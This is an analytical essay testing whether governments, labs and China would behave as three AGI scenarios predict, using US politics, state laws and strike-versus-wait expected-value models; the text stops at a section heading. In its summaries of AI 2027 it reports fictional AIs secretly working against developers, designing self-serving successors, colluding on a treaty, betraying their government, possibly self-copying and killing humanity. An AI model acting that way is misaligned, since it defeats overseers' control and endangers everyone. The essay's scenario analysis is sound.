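# Would the Actors Behave as Written? Objections to Incentives in Published AGI Scenarios

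## What the best-known scenarios say governments and companies will do

An AGI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence, and the world's response to it, might unfold. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many people have predicted when these systems will arrive, but a scenario's author must also predict what people will decide, such as whether a president signs a treaty or whether a company announces its newest model or hides it. The best-known examples are *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Critics of all three have complained that real governments and companies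 would not make the choices they make in these scenarios.

All three texts include an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research themselves. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that pace, a head start of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Everyone in these scenarios therefore cares a great deal about compute, the chips and datacenters that train and run AI, which take years to build. They also care about weights, the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained model, which a thief can copy.

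### A government project by 2028

Before founding an investment firm focused on AGI, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His essay is 165 pages long, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024). Fortune (2025) compared its purpose to that of the Long Telegram, the 1946 cable in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner wanted governments and investors to understand how soon AGI might arrive and what the United States could lose by falling behind.

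Aschenbrenner's scenario begins with companies that treat security as an afterthought, so Chinese spies can steal almost anything they want, while the US government pays little attention. Then models start to automate office work, and someone demonstrates a frightening capability, such as helping amateurs make bioweapons or autonomously hacking a critical system. Around 2026 or 2027, Washington begins to take AGI seriously. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He doubts that the government will literally nationalize the labs, and imagines something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture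 between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. In his scenario, superintelligence follows by 2030.

In the chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, China recognizes the stakes for the same reasons as America and makes an all-out effort, building power plants and datacenters faster than the US can and stealing the algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and could even let the leader destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent. He therefore calls an early arms control treaty "fanciful", since each side would be too tempted to break it with a crash program. He wants the US and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and use some of that time for safety. Once the US is clearly going to win, it offers China noninterference in its affairs and a share of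 the peaceful benefits in return for accepting a nonproliferation regime, and China agrees because it knows it cannot win.

Aschenbrenner recognizes that this sequence is weakest before the offer, and writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous" at the start. These would be preventive strikes, meaning cyber or physical attacks on a rival that has not yet gained the advantage the attacker fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on the same danger. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back from aggressive bids for AI dominance because they expect their rivals to sabotage them.

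### A six-to-four vote in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a readable story. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox say millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance. To avoid singling out real firms, the writers invented a leading lab called OpenBrain. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent, which Beijing turns into a national project.

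OpenBrain decides early to build models that are good at AI research, and in January 2027 it keeps its latest, Agent-2, for its own use. By then, China's General Secretary, who had long distrusted software companies, has given in to the hawks in his party and begun to pool the country's AI researchers and chips under DeepCent. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. Someone raises the idea of nationalizing the company, but the President takes tech industry leaders' advice to wait and asks only for better security. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights before security improves enough to stop them. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. In July the trailing labs lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President supports OpenBrain. By August China has 10 percent of the world's compute, while American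 companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20. Chinese diplomats approach their American counterparts about an arms control treaty, without success.

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human, is secretly working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent, the Chinese project, is two months behind. Stopping would give up that lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent or get a treaty at the last minute, and the committee members consider both options extreme. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which two members switch sides and it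 votes 6–4 to slow down.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain's leaders apply quick fixes and persuade themselves the problem is gone. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. The General Secretary fears that American AI could topple his government, and his own safety experts have alarmed him, so he offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. The President turns him down because America is winning. American officials then give Agent-5 more and more authority, including over weapons, and Chinese officials do the same with their own AI. The two systems arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

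If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who find enough proof to shut Agent-4 down. The company loses its lead as a result. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing labs and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The heads of those labs agree in exchange for a place in the merged project. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war, but the two governments do not trust each other, and nothing happens for months. In February 2028 the President chooses to race for outright victory rather than compromise. The two countries' AIs still negotiate a treaty that summer, but the Chinese AI, which has no loyalty to China, betrays its government. Humans keep control of the American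 AI, though it is less clear which humans, since a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials holds the real power.

### A treaty in 2029

Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published its next large scenario on 9 July 2026, after about a year of work. Larsen, the scenario's lead author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the arrival of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of the single year the present course would allow. In the scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched the project, explains that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the agreement.

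The agreement requires large concessions from its parties. According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, a reader's guide on Substack, each country first declares its compute publicly, and all new training runs stop. Training resumes after long negotiations, under a regime called total research transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The leading labs thus give up most of their advantage, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario dozens of companies around the world catch up with them. The agreement also forbids rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to the 80,000 Hours summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

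Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* starts enforcement with chips. It points out that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and that all of them are in the US, China or places that depend on one or the other. The two governments can therefore order that chips go only to licensed, jointly audited datacenters. The audits are backed by mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), an arrangement in which the US and China can each destroy the other's compute. MACD resembles MAIM in that the threat of losing datacenters restrains each side, but the two governments create this vulnerability by treaty, whereas the threat under MAIM comes from rivals who have no agreement.

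Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan differ more on incentives than on technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals would collapse because each party would gain too much by cheating, so he hopes for a leader who spends part of a healthy lead on safety. The AI Futures Project expects that no leader will have much of a lead, or will slow down alone with whatever lead it has, so it hopes for a treaty. Each proposal depends on actors doing what the other's author thinks would be against their interests.

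### Forecasts and recommendations

Whether an objection of this sort weakens a scenario depends on what its author was trying to do. *AI 2027* states on its website that its "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. It is a modal story, meaning that its writers chose the single most likely next step each time. If a critic shows that the President would probably have accepted China's offer in November 2027, then the forecast is wrong at that point, and the rest of that ending is no longer supported.

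The slowdown ending is less of a forecast than the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as what seemed most plausible. They then asked what would most likely have to happen, from the same branching point, for humans to stay in control. They say that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, and that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem of giving AI the right goals. A critic who finds the government's takeover of five companies improbable therefore does not contradict them unless the critic can also name a likelier way for humans to stay in control.

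In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They had also allowed from the start that progress from AIs that do most of a research engineer's job to AIs that beat humans at everything might be about five times slower or faster than in the story. A delay alone therefore leaves much of the forecast intact, but it may change who has time to act. In the story, eight months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote. At a fifth of the speed, that would take more than three years, long enough for Congress to legislate or a rival to prepare an attack.

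*AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its writers do not expect governments to adopt the plan, though they do predict what would follow if governments did. Tóth Csaba, a reader who commented under the launch post, doubted that politicians would even connect AI with China, because in their minds these are separate issues. That would be a serious objection to a forecast, but for a proposal it mostly describes the work advocates have to do, unless the obstacle is too great for anyone to overcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues do claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for, so they still have to address such doubts. The argument that China would sign in 2029 and cheat in 2031 is different, because it disputes the writers' prediction of what the deal would lead to. If that argument is right, the recommendation fails too.

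Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to classify because it both predicts a government project and recommends one. In *IV. The Project* he says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he argues at length that a government project is the only sane option. Either claim could be true without the other. Washington might never start such a project even if it should, or it might start one that doesn't bring the benefits he expects. He was also writing for the people whose behavior he was predicting. If an official read the essay and then pushed for a national project, that would be evidence for the forecast, but the forecast would have helped bring it about.

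### What an incentive objection has to show

An incentive objection is the claim that an actor in a scenario could see and take a better option than the one the author gave it. A critic making this objection grants the author's forecast of how fast AI will improve but disputes how the actor responds.

In an invented scenario, a country called Norland depends on a river, and its upstream neighbor is building a dam that will cut off the water within the year. Norland protests at the United Nations until the river runs dry. A critic objects that Norland would have sent saboteurs in March. The critic must first show that Norland had a better option than protesting. Suppose the water is worth 100 to Norland, protest achieves nothing, and a raid costs 20 and has an even chance of stopping the dam for good. The raid is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so it is a better option than protest.

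To argue that Norland would have raided the dam instead of protesting, a critic must show four things, and such objections tend to be weak on the last three. First, the raid must be the better option. Second, Norland must be able to carry it out, which takes people who can reach the dam and a government that can give the order. Third, Norland must have seen the danger in March, when a raid would still work. If the neighbor passed the dam off as a bridge until November, the critic is crediting Norland with knowledge that only the reader has. Fourth, the neighbor's response must not cancel the gain. If the neighbor answers the raid by bombing a port worth 40, the raid's value drops from 30 to −10, and protest was the better choice.

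"Better" here has to mean better by the actor's own standards, and the actor is usually a person rather than a country or company. In *AI 2027*, the heads of the trailing labs let the President close their AGI projects. Their shareholders might well object, but the executives themselves get seats on the body that controls superintelligence, so the company's interest would not explain why they agreed.

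Scenario authors can also reasonably have their actors make mistakes. Kokotajlo and colleagues do so openly when, in January 2028, the Chinese leadership "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to adopt a safety method that happens to slow it only a little. Critics add nothing by calling this unwise, because the story already presents it as a mistake. They have to argue that these particular leaders, with their advisers and information, would have been unlikely to make it.

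## Whether the US government would act sooner, later or differently

The White House in *AI 2027* knows far more about OpenBrain's work than the public does. In January 2027 the company limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group, which Kokotajlo and colleagues list in a footnote as 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials, 15 of them from the White House. The other officials come from the Defense and Energy departments, the US AI Safety Institute and the federal cybersecurity agency, and none come from Congress or the courts.

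The President is well informed in February, when AI has just risen from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. But the President's advisers warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for tighter security.

### A government that works for the leading lab

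The story's government does a great deal over the next eight months. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone who works on the company's models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions, and so do employees who sympathize with AI safety, because they might leak. In August the White House tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut back its internet connections and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Officials also draw up emergency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act to give the trailing labs' datacenters to OpenBrain, and another covers physical attacks on datacenters in China. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control.

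Nearly all of this protects OpenBrain or holds back its rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that OpenBrain stays on good terms with the executive branch because only the executive branch could stop the company. The White House can also cut red tape for it, override state laws and perhaps slow its competitors. In return, officials get early access to a technology they expect to decide the contest with China. This mutual benefit explains the President's restraint better than passivity does.

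After the October leak, officials worry about job losses, a misaligned AI and how much power a private company has acquired. They consider replacing the CEO but back off when employees protest. Instead, they set up the Oversight Committee by amending OpenBrain's existing contract with the Pentagon.

Critics could point out that the President had a chance to ask for seats on a joint committee in February, when he was already adding security requirements to the same contract. This would have needed no new law and been far less drastic than nationalization. The committee would also have had eight months to learn the work before its hardest vote. It is less clear that he would have wanted a committee then, because OpenBrain's safety team had found that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company but had no evidence that it would try. The officials who saw the model were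 mostly interested in its hacking.

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project says major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, and that it expects governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027. It draws on more than 30 runs of a tabletop exercise, a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that starts at that point in the story. In some runs, but not all, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company, so the starting position does not determine what a government will do. The players have included lab researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, who may not behave as a president would.

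### A national project by 2028

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to take charge. In *Situational Awareness* he compares its response to two earlier emergencies, in which the government moved at very different speeds. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP to deal with Covid. The government was much slower to pursue the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, it formed a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

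The choice of precedent matters a great deal because *AI 2027* moves so quickly. The President and his advisers agree in May 2027 that AGI is probably imminent, and the Oversight Committee votes in October. In those five months, a government moving as fast as it did in 2020 could accomplish something, but one moving as slowly as it did after Einstein's letter would barely have started. The bomb also seems the closer comparison, because a merged research project at a secure site needs a new organization, whereas governments in 2020 mostly spent money and told people to stay home, which they can do quickly. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", but his timetable gives it more time, with the project under way by 2028 at the latest and the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029.

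He can also assume the public has more warning, because AI is visibly automating office work before his project begins. OpenBrain, by contrast, keeps its best models to itself, so most of the country learns about them late.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* disagree most directly about how the government would respond to Chinese espionage. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs is fairly likely to help trigger the project, since every member of Congress would then have a strong opinion. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights themselves, an even bigger shock, and the President responds with more guards and some cyberattacks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national effort, states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and Washington did not take over the labs in response.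 This supports the restrained President of *AI 2027* only slightly, because an allegation in a report is much weaker than a theft caught in progress.

The idea of a government AGI project did reach Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In November 2025 President Trump directed the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to build AI for science, in an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. In October 2026 he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). But the leading labs are still separate, competing companies, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars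 for them. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. The task force may also prove similar to the 1939 committee, which looked ineffective for two years.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay on a personal blog, objects to the project itself. It points out that Aschenbrenner calls himself a big believer in the private sector a few pages before he calls for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. This overstates the contradiction, because Aschenbrenner says he changed his mind about AGI when he joined a lab and saw how unprepared it was, and the arrangement he expects looks more like defense contracting than state ownership.

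Kannegieter (2024) challenges the forecast's technical basis in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a Lawfare article. He argues that Aschenbrenner makes several assumptions without proof, including that models can reason, that training data will not run out and that researchers will stop models from making things up. AI has since passed many of the limits he described. For example, he cited the ARC puzzles, on which the best model then scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. Within five months, OpenAI's o3 model had scored above that human average.

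Kannegieter's political warning has held up better. He writes that if leaders believe a race for superintelligence will be over in a few years, they could rationalize almost anything to win it. He compares this to the Cold War, when fear of communism spreading from country to country led the US to support coups in Latin America and fight in Vietnam. He accepts that a frightened government might nationalize labs, push out foreign researchers or ban some large models, but worries that it would act too soon, in response to a false alarm. Most critics of *AI 2027* instead object that the scenario's government is more competent than the real one would be, or that it ignores an angry public.

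### Chips for China

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, thought *AI 2027* was wrong to expect basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. A few weeks after publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the administration varied wildly in the quality of its policy but was not immune to good advice about AI. They cited its recent decision to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits.

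The administration reversed that decision about three months later. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 again, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so permission to sell did not automatically give China more computing power.

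This matters to the plot because the story's export controls help OpenBrain keep its lead. They help hold China to about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its share falls to 10 percent by August 2027. By then DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips, and the White House tightens the controls again. If a president sold China better chips for a share of the proceeds, OpenBrain would have a smaller lead, or none, by the time of the committee's vote.

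The reversal strengthens Harms's objection, but "unpredictable" may be the wrong word for it. Trump received money for each concession, and he was negotiating with China over trade throughout 2025. A president who cares more about revenue and a trade deal than about a lead in AI might well have made the same choices. If so, the scenario is wrong to give the President the priorities of a national security official.

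Trump's statements on AI risk are harder to explain this way. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Early in November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A scenario writer could have defended almost any next step for the President that autumn. This uncertainty makes the government's steady support for one company in *AI 2027* less likely than it looks from any single month of the story, but it doesn't mean that the scenario's government acts too slowly or too quickly.

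### Public anger and the Gallup poll

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought that *AI 2027* underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. Harms expected people to react little even to very advanced models, and to think better of AI companies than they do in the scenario, where OpenBrain's net approval is −35 in July 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would probably fall once people started losing jobs.

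In reply to AI Explained, they forecast that only 4 percent of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, partly because the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and partly because the poll is hard to move. They noted that climate change had scored 1 percent the month before, and they doubted that hacking AIs would worry people more than four times as much.

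The October 2027 chapter seems to contradict this, since 20 percent of Americans there name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, that is enough for AI to top Gallup's list for the first time. The two figures are compatible if the 4 percent refers to the months before the whistleblower's leak, when the public knows little about OpenBrain's best models. The share naming AI would then have to grow fivefold within weeks. The story gives some reasons for such a jump. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by a percentage point in a year. But the writers had defended the lower figure by saying that the poll barely moves, so they need to explain why one newspaper story moves it so far. People already had reasons to worry in July, when OpenBrain announced AGI and companies nearly stopped hiring programmers.

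Gallup (2026) asks people "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts their open-ended answers into categories. Its *Most Important Problem* table has no category for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", was below half a percent from May to July 2026 and 1 percent in August and September, level with climate and the environment. The category probably misses some worry about AI, since a person who expects to lose a job to it may answer "unemployment". Even so, the writers' forecast of a muted public looks more accurate so far than AI Explained's objection to it.

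Forecasters expect that to change. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) is a forecasting-site question about Gallup's figure for January 2028. The crowd's estimate was 19.3 percent on one version of the page and 11.7 percent on another. One argument for a low number was that Gallup allows several answers and even immigration had reached only 14 percent. The higher estimate is close to the 20 percent in the story's October chapter, and the lower one is about halfway between that and 4 percent.

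Anger might also slow AI development without any action by Congress. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that progress slows naturally as AI becomes more important. Startups turn into corporate service providers, customers use up compute that would otherwise go to research, and society pushes back. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects were real but replied that most of the development in their story happens out of public view. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that companies could not keep raising such large sums, or keep governments on their side, without successful public products. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that the intelligence explosion would last only about a year and that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had never released a product, was already worth $30 billion.

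That is a reasonable answer for a single year, but "AI 2027" also allows that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower than in its story. Investors might fund five years of secret work, but it is hard to believe that the public would learn nothing in that time or that politicians would leave the companies alone. With slower progress, the backlash that Leicht predicts would have time to affect what the government does.

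### Congress, the states and the courts

In a single footnote, *AI 2027* attributes the failure of Congress and the courts to stop OpenBrain to their being too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Congress responds to the October leak with subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, passes payments for displaced workers, but it never restricts the technology.

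Congress looks less deferential now than it did when the story was written. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so the President's opponents will run the committees when the story's staffer is drafting the nationalization memo. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If it is right, real legislators will question AI companies months before their fictional counterparts do. Passing laws will be harder. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

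The same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, as one would expect from Gallup's 1 percent. Yet candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, talking about job losses, children's use of chatbots and the effect of datacenters on electricity bills. Politicians evidently did not wait for AI to become voters' most important problem, so scenario writers can infer little from a low Gallup number about when Congress will start paying attention.

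The footnote mentions state governments only as something the White House could overrule to help OpenBrain. Overruling them has proved hard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but states have kept passing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large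 frontier developers.

OpenBrain's office is in San Francisco, so California's law would cover it. The safety researcher who leaks the memo would have some legal protection and somewhere other than a newspaper to take the evidence. State officials might then learn of the problem before October. But the laws would not let them halt Agent-4, and the Illinois audits start only in 2028, after the committee has voted. These laws would mostly change who knows what is happening. That still matters, since Congress is helpless in the story partly because it is uninformed.

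The footnote is right that courts would struggle to stop OpenBrain, since a judge could act only if the company had broken a law. Courts can restrain a president much faster. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Truman relied on his powers as president, whereas the President in *AI 2027* relies on a statute, the Defense Production Act. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president would have to use the Act's remaining powers, such as the power to allocate materials and facilities, and no court has ruled on whether that covers moving one company's datacenters to a competitor.

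Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their footnotes. One warns that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' leaders resisted. Another explains that the plan works in the slowdown ending because those leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute. The scenario thus treats the courts as too slow to matter in February but as a serious obstacle by November, avoided only because the CEOs consent.

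Presidents have already turned to the Act in dealing with AI companies. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers report large training runs, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Act much more aggressively. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in a public statement that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Act to force Anthropic to drop those limits, or to label it a supply chain risk.

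The government chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. About a month later, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. In *AI 2027*, officials threaten the trailing labs' datacenters to help the leader. The real officials in 2026, by contrast, threatened one of the leading labs because it would not accept the military's terms, and Anthropic was in court within weeks.

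## Whether the side that is losing would strike first

American officials in *AI 2027* have a plan to bomb Chinese datacenters even though the US is ahead. China is behind and has more to fear, but it never starts a war.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leaders believe by August 2027 that small differences in AI today will mean critical gaps in military power tomorrow. China's DeepCent is two months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, and has about half as much compute. AI now speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. Doves in Beijing suggest stealing the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a datacenter. Hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. The leadership does neither, and its overtures about arms control fail.

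China's position does not improve in either ending. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November, when the President refuses a pause. In the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs are about equally capable by December, but OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute. China's leaders, who were already preparing to invade Taiwan, fear that America will build an insurmountable lead and consider going to war. Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but nothing comes of the talks.

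Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and that neither trusts the technology for checking whether the other is cheating. Those are good reasons not to sign a treaty, but they don't explain why China stays at peace after failing to get one.

The two countries do sabotage each other's projects. By December 2027 in the slowdown ending, American hacking has slowed DeepCent by about 25 percent, partly because its engineers have to keep testing their data for tampering. By February the figure is 40 percent. Chinese hackers slow OpenBrain too, but by less. The winning side therefore does most of the damage, and its advantage in hacking grows with its lead in AI.

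### The case for attacking

Scott Alexander, who turned the scenario into readable prose, raised this problem himself in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he compares superintelligence to the first atomic bombs. A country that hears its enemy will have the bomb next year can surrender or try something desperate. If everybody can see that America will reach superintelligence three months before China, he writes, China may have to decide whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, such as striking American datacenters. He hopes the danger would lead to a deal instead. Alexander was giving his own opinions, not the whole team's, but the situation he describes is almost exactly that of November 2027 in the race ending, where China does nothing dramatic.

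Readers have asked, more specifically, why China doesn't invade Taiwan. Beijing already claims the island, and losing Taiwan's chip factories would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. China gets some of its chips from Taiwan, both smuggled and legally imported, but makes many of its own.

Katzke and Futerman generalize this worry in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They borrow two assumptions from people who want the US to race, including Aschenbrenner. One is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The US would have no pressing reason to race unless both were true, but together they also imply that China must see an American project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence could make its nuclear weapons useless. China would also have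 to attack before the project succeeded, since it would have no credible threat afterward.

Katzke and Futerman allow three cases in which the losing side might not strike first. The rival may not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the US has nobody to race against. The leader may be able to hide its progress, which they think unlikely for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff. Or the rival may think its chances of winning are too good to risk a war, but then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

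In *AI 2027*, China understands the stakes, and its spies report on OpenBrain until August. In October the *New York Times* reveals Agent-4 to the public. The first two exceptions therefore don't apply. The third might apply in the slowdown ending, where DeepCent has caught up, but it doesn't apply in the race ending.

Katzke and Futerman point out that a country able to steal its rival's research can keep up without fighting, so good security may provoke an attack by removing that option. The White House's wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027. China then has to train its own models, losing its easiest way of keeping up just as its leaders are becoming more afraid.

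The paper models the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. The game doesn't include attacking as a move, so it cannot predict when a government that has lost trust would attack instead of racing.

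Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think an AI project is fairly easy to cripple, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters, and that the AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If they are right, *AI 2027* gets the default outcome wrong. OpenBrain should expect China to sabotage its most ambitious training runs, and the White House should hold the company back for that reason.

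According to Delaney's summary of the MAIM argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop that rival by force. But a government can be terrified of a rival's project and still conclude that an attack would fail or do more harm than it prevented.

### When a strike is worth its cost

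Norland, in the example of the dam, was certain to lose its river. A country that is losing an AI race faces a less certain loss, so the calculation needs another term. Suppose that waiting brings a probability p of a loss L. On average, waiting then costs pL. A strike costs W and has a probability q of averting the loss, so a country that strikes pays W and still faces an expected loss of (1 − q)pL. Striking is the better choice if

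W + (1 − q)pL < pL,

which simplifies to qpL > W.

Suppose the loss is 100, the probability of suffering it is 0.6, and a strike has a 0.5 chance of averting it. Striking is then worthwhile if it does less harm than 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If the leaders think the probability of the loss is only 0.1, the threshold drops to 5. These numbers are illustrative, but two governments with the same weapons and the same enemy could differ by a factor of six in how much harm they would accept from a war, only because they hold different beliefs about how likely the loss is.

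The inequality also explains why the story can have plenty of hacking and no war. A hacking campaign with a 5 percent chance of averting the loss has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, so it is worthwhile if its downside is 2. A war with an even chance of success has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so it isn't worthwhile if its downside is 40.

MAIM depends on the same condition. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act first, while its rival is still training a model. The rival will believe this threat only if it thinks qpL is greater than W for the country making it. Critics of MAIM and defenders of *AI 2027*'s peaceful China can therefore use many of the same arguments.

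### Whether leaders would believe the danger and see it coming

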